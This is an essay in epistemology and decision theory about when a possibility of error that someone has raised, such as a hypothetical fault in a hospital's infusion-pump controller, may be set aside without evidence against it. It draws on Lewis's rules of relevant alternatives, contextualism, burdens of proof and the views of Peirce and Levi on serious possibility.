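# Whether a possibility that has been raised may be set aside without evidence against it

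## The question and the terms it needs

People who approve or judge things for use regularly hear of ways they might be wrong that nobody has confirmed or ruled out. They cannot look into all of these, because each inquiry takes time and money, and anyone with a little imagination can think of one more. So they leave some out, and the question is when they are entitled to. Philosophers have mostly asked which possibilities of error a person must exclude before she counts as knowing something. Decision theorists approach the question through probabilities and losses, and lawyers through rules about who has to prove what.

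An invented case helps compare these approaches. A hospital is about to start using a new controller for its infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. At the last review, an engineer says the controller might lose both alarms if two arrive in the same second. No test has shown this fault or ruled it out. The reviewers estimate a 2% chance of such a fault, based on the record of similar controllers. Releasing a faulty controller would cost $50 million. Delaying the release to find and remove the fault would cost $200,000. May the reviewers leave the engineer's point out of their decision?

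The engineer has presented them with a raised possibility, meaning a way things might be that someone has stated and the people deciding have understood. It is also a failure scenario, because in it the thing under review does not work. The stakes are whatever the hospital loses if its decision rests on a mistake, so for a mistaken release they are $50 million.

### Two readings of "without evidence"

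At the pump review, the test file is empty, so one reviewer can correctly say that there is no evidence for the fault and another that there is no evidence against it. *On the Absence of Evidence* (Tuzet, 2015), a study of legal argument, distinguishes inferring that a claim is true because there is no evidence against it from inferring that a claim is false because there is no evidence for it. Using these inferences, the reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same file. In Tuzet's example of breast implants, "no proof that they are unsafe, so they are safe" has the same form as "no proof that they are safe, so they are unsafe". Neither conclusion follows, because the safety of an implant does not depend on what anyone has proved about it.

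Weaker versions can be sound. Tuzet allows that a lack of evidence for a claim sometimes makes it plausible that the claim is false, depending largely on whether anyone has looked. If he searches a room for Robert, behind the door, under the bed and in the wardrobe, and does not find him, he has good evidence that Robert is not in that room but no evidence about the next one. Similarly, knowing that there are no footprints in the snow differs from not knowing whether there are any. If the hospital's technicians had sent the controller ten thousand pairs of simultaneous alarms and heard every one, they would have evidence against the fault, meaning an observation that is more likely if the possibility is false than if it is true. They have not run such a test, so their lack of evidence for the fault does not yet count against it.

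In an intermediate case, the failure to look is itself informative. Tuzet borrows an example from the legal scholar David Kaye, in which two men could be the father in a paternity suit and the plaintiff has only one of them tested, without explaining why. Even if the result points to that man, her case is weaker than if she had tested both. A manufacturer invites similar suspicion if it could have run the two-alarm test in an afternoon but offers no result when the hospital asks. There is much less reason for suspicion if nobody had thought of the test before that morning.

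"No evidence for it" is also ambiguous, because evidence can be specific or general. A test on this particular controller would give specific evidence, and nothing anyone has observed in it points to a lost alarm. But the reviewers have general evidence from controllers of its kind, and a figure of 2% means that they expect about one in fifty to have such a fault. General evidence can lower a reviewer's concern as well as raise it. A reviewer who had feared a chance of one in ten will worry less after reading the record, and one who had thought the fault impossible will worry more. Either way, they now have an estimate of how likely the fault is, although nobody has tested this controller for it. A possibility with neither kind of evidence behind it is a different and harder case, and a reader who takes "evidence" to mean only "test results" could easily mistake the pump for an example of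 it.

### Elimination, credence and expected loss

To eliminate a possibility is to have evidence that is incompatible with it. *Elusive knowledge*, by the philosopher David Lewis (1996), gives this idea an exact and very strict form. A possibility survives a person's evidence if, were it the real situation, all her perceptual experience and memory would be just as they actually are. Suppose the technicians run the two-alarm test and the log comes out clean. They would have had exactly the same experience if the test rig had been broken and printed a clean log anyway, so that possibility survives. Almost nobody would know anything if knowledge required eliminating every possibility of error by this standard, so Lewis counts a person as knowing a claim if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which the claim is false, except for those that "we are properly ignoring". A relevant alternative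 is a possibility that this exception does not cover.

Engineers use "eliminate" more loosely. They would say that the clean log eliminated the fault if the test covered every way two alarms can coincide, and they would assume that the rig worked and that nobody had altered the log. This usage is reasonable, but it means that eliminating one possibility usually depends on setting others aside. A review board that promised to test everything would therefore still have to decide whether it may set a possibility aside without evidence against it.

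A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The reviewers' credence in the fault is 0.02. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* ties credences to action with a betting principle, by which someone whose credence in a claim is 0.02 may reasonably pay up to $2 for a ticket that returns $100 if the claim is true. The link is imperfect, according to the entry, because a person who hates gambling might refuse the ticket whatever her credence. Bayesians, who take credences as the basic material of rational belief, hold that a person's credences across all the possibilities under consideration should add up to 1. When new evidence comes in, she eliminates every possibility incompatible with it by setting its credence to zero. She then scales up the rest by a common factor, so if she thought one remaining possibility twice as likely as another,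 she still does. Evidence that counts against a possibility without eliminating it lowers its credence but leaves it above zero.

Expected loss combines credences with stakes. To calculate it for an option, multiply each possible loss by the credence that the option will lead to it, then add the results. Release has an expected loss of $1 million, while a delay costs $200,000.

### Four things people call setting aside

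Until the engineer spoke, the reviewers had left out the double alarm because they hadn't thought of it. *Probabilistic Unawareness* illustrates this state with a man named Pierre and a house that may or may not be within a kilometre of an airport. Pierre may be undecided about the airport, or it may never have crossed his mind. If he is undecided, he can consult a map, but he has no reason to do so if he has never thought of airports. Being unaware of the airport also differs from giving it a probability of zero, because he has to think of it to give it any probability. Coming to think of a possibility is also different from ordinary learning. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe the standard Bayesian rule as covering the case where someone learns that a proposition she had already entertained is true. They ask whether the rule can be extended to propositions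 she is entertaining for the first time. The reviewers have now heard and understood the engineer, so they can no longer say that the double alarm hadn't occurred to them.

They might disbelieve her. Disbelief is an all-or-nothing attitude, and Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, shows that such attitudes settle little about how to act. A physicist friend of his believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source, and also that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brake every day but would not bet it on fusion. Two reviewers who both disbelieve in the fault may likewise differ over whether to connect a patient to the pump. Disbelief also causes trouble when it is applied to many possibilities one at a time. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, yet some ticket will win. Similarly,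 a board that disbelieves every item on a long list of remote failure scenarios may have good reason to think that it is wrong about one of them.

Giving the possibility a low credence is also different from leaving it out. At 0.02 the reviewers are confident that the controller keeps its alarms, and most people would call the fault unlikely. But the reviewers still include that 0.02 in the expected loss, where it makes a considerable difference because $50 million is at stake. Minutes of board meetings do not always distinguish "we considered it and thought it very improbable" from "we did not take it into account".

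The remaining sense concerns what people take for granted when they act. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another, and that this acceptance is neither belief nor mere pretence. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, describes a lawyer who believes on the evidence that her client is guilty but reasons and acts in court from the premise that he is innocent. She need not keep to that premise at brunch with friends. She can adopt it in court because acceptance is voluntary, whereas belief (on the usual view, which Soter adopts) responds to evidence more or less automatically. Similarly, a reviewer cannot make herself believe that the controller is sound just because the launch date is close, but she can decide to proceed on that premise. The hospital's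 training office might sensibly accept the premise when scheduling nurses' training on the new display, even while the review board declines to accept it when deciding on release.

In a group, taking something for granted is partly a public matter. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) describes presupposing something as taking it for granted, or acting as if one did, as background one supposes the others in a conversation share. This shared background may be temporary and may differ from what any of them believes. A board can therefore proceed as though the fault were absent even when every member privately gives it a 2% chance.

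This last sense makes the question hard. Strictly speaking, to set a possibility aside is to leave it out of the reasoning behind a decision even though nobody has eliminated it. A person may do this because they disbelieve the possibility or give it a low credence, but they can do either and still take it into account. Since people choose to set possibilities aside, it makes sense to ask for their grounds, which may be practical as well as evidential.

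### Who loses if the evidence settles nothing

Institutions often handle a lack of evidence with a burden of proof, a rule that fixes in advance which side loses if the evidence settles nothing. Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, which requires a party to bring enough evidence to make something an issue, from the burden of persuasion, which requires a party to then prove the claim to some standard. Tuzet gives an example from American employment law. A job applicant shows that he was qualified and that the employer passed him over for someone of another race. If the employer then offers no evidence of any other reason, the applicant wins. Part of the justification is that an employer with an innocent reason could easily have produced evidence of it, so the employer's silence is some evidence that it had no such reason.

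Other burdens have little to do with what is likely. Tuzet follows the philosopher Richard Robinson in reading the presumption of innocence as a decision to treat the accused as innocent, which a court can make without concluding that he is. The same distinction applies to the pump. Without the missing test, the pump is delayed if the hospital requires whoever wants to release a device to show that it is safe, and released if the hospital requires whoever wants a delay to show a fault. The reviewers learn nothing about the controller from either rule, so their credence should stay at 0.02.

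### Three answers

On one view, mentioning a possibility is enough to make it count. The best-known source of this view is Lewis's Rule of Attention, under which people who are attending to a possibility are not ignoring it, and so cannot be properly ignoring it, however far-fetched it is. The rule concerns when it is true to say that someone knows something. A reviewer who accepts the rule and is still thinking about what the engineer said cannot truly say that she knows the controller keeps its alarms. Whether she may vote for release is a separate question. Lewis himself remarks that jurors have more reason to care about what to believe, how strongly to believe it, and how to vote than about whether they can truly claim to know.

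Others hold that a doubt needs a reason. The philosopher Deborah Brown writes in *You look but do not find* that nobody has to disprove the existence of super-intelligent extraterrestrials; the burden lies with those who claim that such things are probable enough to be live options. On this view, the engineer must give her colleagues a reason to take seriously the possibility she raises. An odd reading on the alarm panel would surely be enough. It is less clear whether the record of other controllers would be, since it gives no particular reason to suspect this one.

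The Bayesian answer is to weight possibilities rather than exclude them. The fault gets a credence of 0.02 and influences the decision accordingly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many Bayesians regard it as a secondary question whether a credence is high enough for outright acceptance, and some would drop the question. Bayesians disagree about whether a coherent person may ever give a credence of 0 to a contingent claim, one that could be true or false. If she may not, no reviewer can coherently start by giving the fault a credence of 0. But a board that weighs every possibility on its list has already selected which ones to list. Kim, in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, starts from the premise that rational deliberation requires a person to identify the possibilities relevant to her decision, and asks how she does so.

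For the pump as described, all three answers can lead the board to act in much the same way, because the engineer has raised the possibility, a record supports it, and the record provides a number. Suppose instead that a colleague says the controller might freeze whenever two nurses with the same surname log in on one ward. He has no test, record or mechanism to support this. If mention is enough, his possibility counts just as the lost alarms do. If a doubt needs a reason, the board may set his doubt aside until he gives one. If every possibility gets a weight, someone has to assign one to his, knowing that the board will multiply it by $50 million.

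## Whether mentioning a possibility is enough to make it count

The colleague who worries about nurses with the same surname has only mentioned his worry, and has given the board no reason to share it. Lewis argues that mentioning a possibility can be enough to make a difference, a view he reached through an old puzzle about knowledge.

It sounds contradictory to say that someone knows something but has not eliminated every way she could be wrong. Yet if we count possibilities such as conspiracies and hallucinogens in the tap water, some way of being wrong always remains, so it seems to follow that people know almost nothing. Lewis finds that conclusion absurd. Fallibilists avoid it by accepting that a person can know something without having eliminated every possibility of error. Lewis would choose fallibilism over scepticism if he had to, but he thinks fallibilism sounds wrong to anyone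 who hears it afresh, and he hopes to avoid both.

Lewis's solution depends on the word "every". Someone in a bar who says that every glass is empty, so it's time for another round, is ignoring most of the glasses in the world, and her friends understand her. Lewis thinks that people who talk about knowledge do the same with possibilities of error, so he makes an exception for possibilities that the speakers are properly ignoring. What speakers ignore varies from one conversation to the next, so the same sentence about the same person, with the same evidence, can be true in one conversation and false in another. Philosophers call this view contextualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism*, defenders of contextualism claim that it resolves sceptical puzzles and fits the way people ordinarily attribute knowledge.

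Whether speakers can truly say that someone knows something depends partly on which possibilities the speakers are ignoring, even if that person isn't ignoring them. Lewis imagines detectives asking whether a suspect already knew, when he bought a gun, that he was open to blackmail. The suspect is a professional sceptic who ignores very few possibilities, but the detectives ignore his far-fetched doubts, so they can truly say that he knew. Similarly, if an inspector asks next year whether the hospital's reviewers knew that the controller was sound, the answer will depend partly on what she and her listeners are ignoring.

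### Possibilities that may not be ignored

If speakers could ignore any possibility they liked, knowledge would be too easy to attain. Lewis therefore sets out rules for when a possibility may properly be ignored, starting with rules about which possibilities may not be.

Under Lewis's Rule of Actuality, nobody may properly ignore a possibility that is in fact true. If the controller does lose alarms, the reviewers don't know that it keeps them, however careful they were. Lewis accepts that people may be unable to tell whether they are following this rule, because he is judging whether they know, not how hard they tried. The rule is useless as advice to a review board, because the board would have to find out which faults are real before deciding which ones to look into.

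The Rule of Belief is closer to something a board could apply. It forbids ignoring a possibility if the person whose knowledge is in question gives it a sufficiently high degree of belief, or ought to, given her evidence and the arguments available. Lewis adds that the degree of belief must not be high merely because the possibility is unspecific. "Something is wrong with the controller" is more probable than "the controller loses both alarms if two arrive in the same second" because it covers more cases. Lewis would judge each possibility by a standard that depends on how specific it is.

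Lewis says that the degree of belief needed to stop us from ignoring a possibility may depend on the stakes. When a mistake would be especially disastrous, even quite a low degree of belief can be enough, so few possibilities may be ignored. He notes that he could have made this a separate Rule of High Stakes, and later philosophers have built theories around the idea. In his example, a criminal jury knows that the accused is guilty only if the prosecution has proved it beyond reasonable doubt. But even a jury may ignore some possibilities, such as that a marvellously well-trained dog fired the fatal shot. If the world's greatest dog-trainer had been the victim's mortal enemy, the jurors would have reason to give that possibility a slightly less negligible degree of belief, and they could no longer ignore it.

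Lewis gives no figure for "sufficiently high", but a 2% chance of losing $50 million seems to qualify. If so, the reviewers were never entitled to ignore the double alarm. The record of similar controllers already gave them reason to believe in the fault to that degree, so the engineer drew their attention to something that should have concerned them anyway. Nobody on the board gives the surname fault any noticeable degree of belief, and nobody has shown that they should, so if it counts, it must count under another rule.

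One candidate is Lewis's Rule of Resemblance, under which a possibility may not be ignored if it saliently resembles another that may not be ignored. Lewis uses this to explain why someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know that it will lose, however long the odds. The possibilities in which each ticket wins resemble one another, and one of them is actual, so none may be ignored. For the pump, the rule would plausibly cover alarms that arrive half a second apart. The colleague might claim that it covers his nurses too, since in both cases the software receives two similar inputs and mishandles them. Lewis offers no measure of resemblance that would settle this. He also excludes one kind of resemblance. The person would have the same evidence in every uneliminated possibility as in the actual situation, and if that resemblance counted, no uneliminated possibility could be ignored. Lewis admits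 that he doesn't know how to exclude it without an ad hoc exception.

### Possibilities that people may take for granted

Other rules are permissive. The Rule of Reliability lets people presume that perception, memory and testimony are working properly in the case at hand. Two Rules of Method let them presume that a sample is representative and that the best explanation of their evidence is the true one. A reviewer who reads a clean test log relies on all of these rules. She trusts her eyesight and the technicians' reports, and she takes ten thousand pairs of test alarms to be a fair sample of the alarms on a ward.

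The last permission, the Rule of Conservatism, lets us ignore a possibility if the people around us normally ignore it and everyone knows that they do. Lewis suggests that this may be a special case of reliability, since what people generally presuppose tends to be true. That seems reasonable where a community's mistakes are regularly corrected, but it is less reassuring for rare faults in new equipment, which a whole industry could overlook for years.

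Other considerations can override all these permissions. For instance, the Rule of Actuality overrides the Rule of Reliability when someone really is hallucinating. The permissions also lapse as soon as people stop ignoring the possibility in question. Spectre (2018) points out in *Compartmentalized Knowledge* that being allowed to ignore a possibility makes no difference if we are in fact attending to it.

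### The Rule of Attention

Under Lewis's Rule of Attention, a possibility counts once people are thinking about it. Lewis describes the rule as "more a triviality than a rule". People who are thinking about a possibility aren't ignoring it, so they can't be properly ignoring it, even if it would have been proper to ignore it a minute earlier.

Lewis illustrates this with Bill, who spends all his spare money on gambling. We say, truly, that we know Bill will never be rich. Then someone remarks that he has a lottery ticket and might win. Although nobody has learned anything new about Bill, we can no longer truly say that we know he will lose, or even that we know he will never be rich.

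The rule is trivial only because of how Lewis worded his exception, as he acknowledges. A contented fallibilist would rather make an exception for possibilities that we *could* properly have ignored. With that change, the sceptic can keep talking about deceiving demons without anyone losing knowledge, because attention alone never makes a possibility relevant. Lewis calls this a standoff. He chose his wording to explain why sceptical arguments seem irresistible, at least for a while, and someone who finds them easy to resist doesn't need that explanation. Lewis offers a definition on which mention is enough, and recommends it because it explains how sceptics manage to sway people, but he hasn't shown independently that mention is enough.

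Whether mentioning a possibility sways people is partly an empirical question. In a stock example, someone looks at a table that appears red, and a companion points out that a white table under red light would look the same. Contextualists expect people to be less ready to say that she knows the table is red once this possibility has been raised. Some early surveys cast doubt on such effects, but several later experiments found that making a possibility of error salient can make both ordinary people and philosophers less inclined to attribute knowledge. These results give some support to Lewis's premise that mentioning a possibility sways people, but less to his explanation of why it does. Other philosophers have suggested that people are responding to a change in what is at stake or in what it would be appropriate to say, or are making a mistake. Someone might also stop saying "she knows"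 while still thinking it just as likely that the table is red.

Lewis's own examples also seem to conflict with the rule. Spectre doubts that the rule lets us ignore the dog, because once we discuss whether jurors may ignore it, we are attending to it. If the jurors have never thought of the dog, they could truly say to each other that they know the accused is guilty. But what matters is what the speaker ignores, so Lewis's readers, who have just been told about the dog, cannot truly say that the jurors know. Lewis concedes the general point near the end of his paper. He says he bent the rules to get his message across, and could have avoided this by carefully separating talk about knowledge from talk about how the word "know" works.

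Spectre's main objection concerns people whose thinking is divided. Lewis describes two epistemologists who discuss far-fetched doubts on a bushwalk without losing their way. He suggests that one compartment of each mind attends to the doubts while another, which navigates, does not. He also suggests that a person knows something if any of her compartments knows it. So, Spectre argues, a person can attend to a sceptical possibility and still have the knowledge that attention was supposed to destroy. If this is right, the Rule of Attention is much less strict than it looks, even as a rule about knowledge.

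### How a jury can vote without claiming to know

Lewis allows that people can sometimes go back to ignoring a possibility after it has been mentioned. Suppose someone tells the detectives to suspect the butler because she believes he has a criminal record. When it turns out that the record belonged to the previous butler, she wishes she had never brought him up, and everyone would prefer to forget about him. They can tacitly agree to talk as if they were ignoring the possibility, and before long they really will be ignoring it.

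This works because the speakers want the same thing. In court they may not. If counsel for the defence tells a far-fetched story, the jurors may wish that they hadn't heard it, but counsel will hardly help them forget it. Lewis thinks that they might have good reason to bend the rules of cooperative conversation and try to ignore the story anyway. At first they would only be pretending, or deceiving themselves, though the pretence might ripen into genuine ignoring. Do they know in the meantime that the accused is guilty? Lewis says that there may be no definite answer. It is here that he remarks that jurors have more important things to settle than whether they know. (Sarah Moss has since applied Lewis's account of knowledge to the criminal standard of proof.)

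This concession greatly limits how far the Rule of Attention can guide a decision-maker. Under the rule, a juror who can't stop thinking about the story can't correctly say "I know he did it". But she can still think the story very improbable, and the rule doesn't forbid her to vote guilty. Similarly, hearing about the nurses need not raise a reviewer's credence that the controller will freeze, or change her estimate of the expected loss from release.

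To "ignore" something can mean failing to have it in mind or deliberately disregarding it, and the two senses are easy to confuse here. Piazza and Dolcini (2015) take up this distinction in *Possibilities regained*. When people in Macau complain that taxi drivers ignore their raised hands, they mean ignoring in the second sense, that the drivers see them and drive on. Lewis's Rule of Attention concerns the first sense, in which nobody can ignore something at will. Setting a possibility aside is usually ignoring it in the second sense. A board that discusses the surname fault for a minute and moves on has attended to it and set it aside, and Lewis's rule doesn't settle whether the board should have done so.

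The rule is no better a guide when a possibility is ignored, since on Lewis's account people can know things merely by never having thought of the alternatives. Lihoreau (2008), in *Relevant alternatives contextualism and ordinary contingent knowledge*, gives the example of a man on the other side of the world who had oysters for lunch. Lihoreau has never heard of the man and has no evidence about his lunch. But Lihoreau is ignoring every possibility in which the man ate something else, none of these possibilities is actual, and he has no reason to believe any of them. The resemblance between oysters and other foods, such as mussels, isn't salient to him either. So by Lewis's rules Lihoreau knows that the man had oysters, which is absurd.

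Lewis anticipated something like this. He grants that there is knowledge by ignoring alone, but says that nobody can claim it, because mentioning a particular case draws attention to the alternatives. This may keep speakers from making absurd claims, but it doesn't make the knowledge worth having. Suppose another hospital's controller is sound, no record of faults exists, and no one there has thought of a double alarm. The staff could count as knowing that their controller is free of the fault, and they would lose this knowledge if a more thorough review raised the possibility. The hospital would therefore keep more knowledge of this kind by excluding engineers who were likely to think of new faults.

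Parts of Lewis's view help him avoid recommending this. He distinguishes better from worse knowledge. If he looks around his study without finding Possum the cat, he may know that Possum isn't there, but he knows it better if he also checks the closed drawers. His knowledge then depends more on elimination and less on ignoring, so it is more likely to survive if someone asks about the drawers. He also guesses that the word "know" is a messy short-cut for creatures who cannot keep track of every possibility they have eliminated, and says that the serious business of science is eliminating possibilities and changing beliefs accordingly. A review board can keep track by recording in minutes and spreadsheets which tests it ran and what it still considers possible. That record is much more informative than a statement that it knows the pump is safe.

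### Hearing a possibility and taking it seriously

Even as an account of knowledge, the Rule of Attention strikes many philosophers as too strong. Blome-Tillmann, in *Knowledge and Presuppositions*, gives the example of a father who sees his teenage son climb out of the bedroom window at night. When the father confronts him the next morning, the son asks how he knows it wasn't a dream. By Lewis's rule, the father must now admit that he doesn't know his son sneaked out. Blome-Tillmann says that of course the father knows, because he saw it happen.

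Blome-Tillmann thinks, against Lewis, that people can ignore a possibility while thinking about it, as long as they don't take it seriously. He makes this precise with his Rule of Presupposition, which uses Stalnaker's notion of what speakers presuppose. Under this rule, speakers may not properly ignore a possibility that is compatible with what they are taking for granted in the conversation. The parent can make it clear that the dream possibility is not to be taken seriously. The conversation then continues on the presupposition that he was awake, and he still knows what he saw.

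This gives speakers some control over the standard, since they can partly choose what to presuppose. One might worry that the hospital board could then come to know that the controller is sound by agreeing to presuppose it. Blome-Tillmann answers that his rule only adds to the possibilities that people must eliminate. If another of Lewis's rules already makes a possibility relevant, presupposing that it is false doesn't help. The board could not dispose of the double alarm in this way, because the Rule of Belief would still apply to it. But it could decline to take the surname fault seriously. The colleague's remark would then make no difference to what the board knew, so long as the board had no reason to believe in the fault and the controller did not in fact have it or anything saliently like it.

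The Rule of Presupposition can be too lenient when people judge in hindsight what someone knew. Blome-Tillmann's later paper *Presuppositional Epistemic Contextualism and the Problem of Known Presuppositions* describes a counterexample to his own view. Hannah and Sarah have an urgent bill to cover, but the queues at the bank are long on Friday afternoon. Hannah was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so they take the risk of returning the next morning, and they find the bank open. At a dinner party that evening, John points out that banks do change their hours. "I guess you're right," Hannah says, and admits that she didn't know it would be open. Her admission seems true. But everyone at the party now knows that the bank was open and takes it for granted, so the Rule of Presupposition lets them ignore the possibility that it was closed. Lewis's rule handles the case easily, since John has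 just drawn attention to that possibility. Blome-Tillmann keeps his approach and proposes adding the Rule of Evidence-Based Ignoring to deal with the case.

People who review decisions after the fact face the same problem. If the hospital releases the pump untested and no alarm is ever lost, that is no evidence that the reviewers knew none would be. In Blome-Tillmann's starker example, Peter points a revolver with one bullet and seven empty chambers at his head, pulls the trigger and survives. He can truly say afterwards that he didn't know the chamber would be empty. The existing rules are enough to explain this, because the possibility of a loaded chamber so closely resembled Peter's actual situation until he fired.

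### When one person raises a doubt and another resists

Presuppositions are harder to identify when people disagree about them. Suppose the chair of the review board says, "We know it won't freeze," and the colleague replies, "No, we don't." The chair is using a relaxed standard and the colleague a strict one. Which of them is right?

In 2004, the philosopher Keith DeRose examined this kind of dispute by comparing a conversation to a game whose scoreboard shows, among other things, the current standard for knowledge. If each speaker has a personal scoreboard, the chair and the colleague can both be speaking truly, but then they only seem to contradict each other. DeRose therefore looks for a single scoreboard that applies to both. A blog commentary, *Keith DeRose, on Single Scoreboard Semantics* (2023), describes several ways this might work. On a "binding arbitration" model, a reasonable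 third party would decide between the speakers. On an "exploding scoreboard" model, there is no correct score once the speakers push for different standards, and neither claim is true or false. DeRose prefers a "gap view", on which neither the sceptic nor her opponent speaks truly when their standards diverge. *Skepticism and Objective Contexts* (2013), a critique of DeRose, agrees that the two claims have no truth value, but relies on a different conception of context.

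According to the same commentary, Verena Gottschling objects that a single scoreboard conflicts with the intuition that each speaker can keep her own standard. Personal scoreboards, though, conflict with the intuition that the speakers contradict each other. She would give up the second intuition and say that a shift in what "know" means makes the claims feel contradictory when they are not.

On the gap view, oddly, the colleague can stop the chair from truly saying "we know", but he cannot thereby make "we don't know" true. The result is a stalemate over the word "know", and the members still have to decide whether to spend money on the fault he raised. They might appoint an arbitrator, such as the chair, to rule on which possibilities to pursue. That would settle what the board does next without affecting how likely the controller is to freeze.

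Piazza and Dolcini think the problem starts with an earlier assumption, that a listener must attend to whatever a speaker brings up. They adapt a story by Isaac Singer in which Gimpel comes home to find a man asleep beside his wife, Elka. In one version, the rabbi suggests, perhaps to ease the tension, that Gimpel may have hallucinated. Neither man means it as a challenge, and both soon drop it, much as the detectives stop considering the butler. In another, Elka makes the same suggestion to defend herself. She and Gimpel have not agreed to ignore it, so it should count by Lewis's rule, but Gimpel still seems able to claim correctly that he knows what he saw. In a third, the rabbi makes the suggestion because Elka has told him, falsely, that Gimpel suffers from hallucinations. This gives the rabbi a weak reason for doubt, so Gimpel has to address it.

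The three versions differ only in how the possibility came up. Piazza and Dolcini accordingly distinguish discovered possibilities from invented ones. People discover a possibility when new information, a memory or some special reason leads them to it. If we hear that a zoo has been replacing its zebras with painted mules to save money, we have discovered the possibility that the animal in front of us is a mule. Harold, by contrast, invents a possibility when he rejects a radio weather report because a stranger might have slipped into the studio and read out his own. Piazza and Dolcini propose restricting the Rule of Attention to discovered possibilities. Under the resulting Rule of Discovery, Harold's suggestion would not deprive anyone of knowledge about the weather unless he could explain what led him to it.

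They also point out that a person can raise a possibility to avoid facing the evidence. In the 1950s, a tobacco industry committee used R. A. Fisher's claim that scientists did not know that smoking causes cancer, because they had not ruled out the possibility that a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. If mentioning a possibility were enough to make it count in a decision, anyone who wanted to delay the decision could do so just by mentioning one.

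By this test, the engineer discovered the possibility of a double alarm, assuming the record of similar controllers led her to it, and her colleague invented the surname fault. But the test depends on how the speaker arrived at the possibility, so its result can change even if the possibility stays the same. If the colleague remembers tomorrow that a ward computer once mixed up two nurses called Patel, the surname fault will count as discovered. A board applying the test would therefore have to ask him where the idea came from.

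*Normative scorekeeping* goes further in the same direction. It defends a version of contextualism in which the standard for knowledge depends on which possibilities of error the people in a conversation have reason to consider, whether or not those possibilities are salient. Mentioning a possibility would then be neither necessary nor sufficient to make it count. If the record of similar controllers gave the reviewers a reason to consider the double alarm, they had that reason before the engineer spoke.

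## Whether a doubt needs a reason behind it

If a possibility counts only when there is reason to consider it, the board may answer "it might freeze" by asking why anyone should think so, and set the possibility aside if no one gives a reason. Scientists and philosophers have defended this kind of reply for three hundred years, but mostly to defend conclusions for which they already had good support. The hospital's reviewers are not quite in that position.

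### Doubts about what people already have reason to believe

In *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, Newton tells scientists to treat conclusions they have inferred by induction from observation as "accurately or very nearly true", whatever contrary hypotheses anyone may imagine, until new observations make those conclusions more accurate or show that they have exceptions. He added this rule, his fourth rule of reasoning, to the third edition in 1726, and Kirsten Walsh, writing on a University of Otago blog, calls it arguably the most important of the four. Suppose that astronomers infer from planets, moons and falling stones that all bodies attract one another. Under Newton's rule, they need not change the law because a critic says that some distant body might be different, but they must refine or limit it if she reports a comet that doesn't move as the law predicts.

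Newton's rule is little help to a reviewer who wants to dismiss the double alarm. Nobody has inferred from observation that this controller keeps both alarms. The reviewers have inferred that about one in fifty controllers of its kind has such a fault. The rule is therefore a reason to keep the 2% estimate, for instance when someone imagines, without evidence, that this manufacturer is more careful than most.

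The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a similar point about belief in general. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), he opposed Descartes's teaching that philosophy must begin with universal doubt, because he thought that people who try this only pretend to doubt. Olsson explains in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (2006) that Peirce held that the bare logical possibility of error does not make a belief doubtful, and that turning a statement into a question produces only "paper" doubt. Real doubt, for Peirce, needs positive reasons and usually begins with a surprise. A nurse who sees two alarms on the screen but heard only one has had such a surprise, but a colleague's "what if?" does not give a reviewer one.

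A doubt can be sincere without being reasonable. An anxious reviewer may really doubt the controller for no reason, and a complacent one may feel no doubt even after reading a worrying log. The board needs Peirce's claim about reasons for doubt, because relying on his contrast between real and pretended doubt would let the most anxious member decide.

In "Other Minds" (1946), J. L. Austin looked at how people ordinarily challenge one another's claims. In his example, someone says that there is a goldfinch in the garden and that he can tell by its red head. A critic may fairly reply that plenty of other birds have red heads, because this points to a definite gap in the evidence. A blog post from Oxford University Press describes how philosophers repeat such challenges until they ask how anyone knows that he isn't dreaming, which nobody can answer. Austin's response is "Enough is enough: it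 doesn't mean everything." The evidence has to rule out other descriptions of the bird only within reason and for present purposes. According to *Austin's Way with Skepticism Revisited* (2022), Austin held that he could know the bird was a goldfinch without doing enough to show that it wasn't stuffed, unless he had a special reason to suspect that it was.

A sceptic can argue that Austin doesn't know that the bird isn't stuffed, and that if he doesn't know this, he can't know that it is a goldfinch. *Austin's Way with Skepticism Revisited* argues that Austin would have rejected neither premise. Another reading is that in an ordinary garden people do know that the bird isn't stuffed, and that someone with no information on the matter would not know that it was a goldfinch. This reading seems more useful to the board, because people know that hardly anyone puts stuffed birds in gardens, whereas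 the reviewers know nothing comparable about what this controller does with two alarms in one second.

Wittgenstein gives an example of the same difference in *On Certainty*. He asks whether he can doubt that he has a brain, although nobody has ever seen it, and answers, "Grounds for doubt are lacking!" He can imagine surgeons opening his skull and finding it empty, but everything he knows supports his having a brain. The reviewers' empty test file gives them no such support for trusting the controller.

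### Levi on serious possibility

The philosopher Isaac Levi turned Peirce's idea into an exact theory, which starts from a person's full beliefs, the things she treats as settled. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, defines a serious possibility for her as anything consistent with those beliefs. She discounts everything else completely. *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology* (Tamminga, 2003) quotes Levi on the possibilities she discounts: "We do not assign them small probabilities of being true."

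A serious possibility can have a probability of zero. Levi describes a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The probability that the game will end is 1, but an endless run of tails is still a serious possibility because nothing the players believe rules it out.

Supposing something does not make it seriously possible either. The board can work out what nurses should do if a pump froze, and write a drill for it, while fully believing that these pumps cannot freeze. The exercise leaves the board's full beliefs unchanged, so it does not change what is seriously possible. Levi (1998), in *Pragmatism and Change of View*, credits Peirce's *The Fixation of Belief* with the related observation that writing down a question about an assumption is not enough to create a doubt worth investigating.

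On Levi's view, the fault described by the colleague who worries about surnames can be a serious possibility even though he has given no ground for it. If the reviewers fully believe that nothing about a login can affect the controller, they may discount the fault until they have reason to reopen that belief. But if they have no settled view about logins, the fault is consistent with everything they fully believe, which makes it a serious possibility by Levi's definition. They may think it extremely improbable, but they cannot exclude it by pointing out that he has no evidence, because Levi requires reasons only for reopening beliefs that are already settled.

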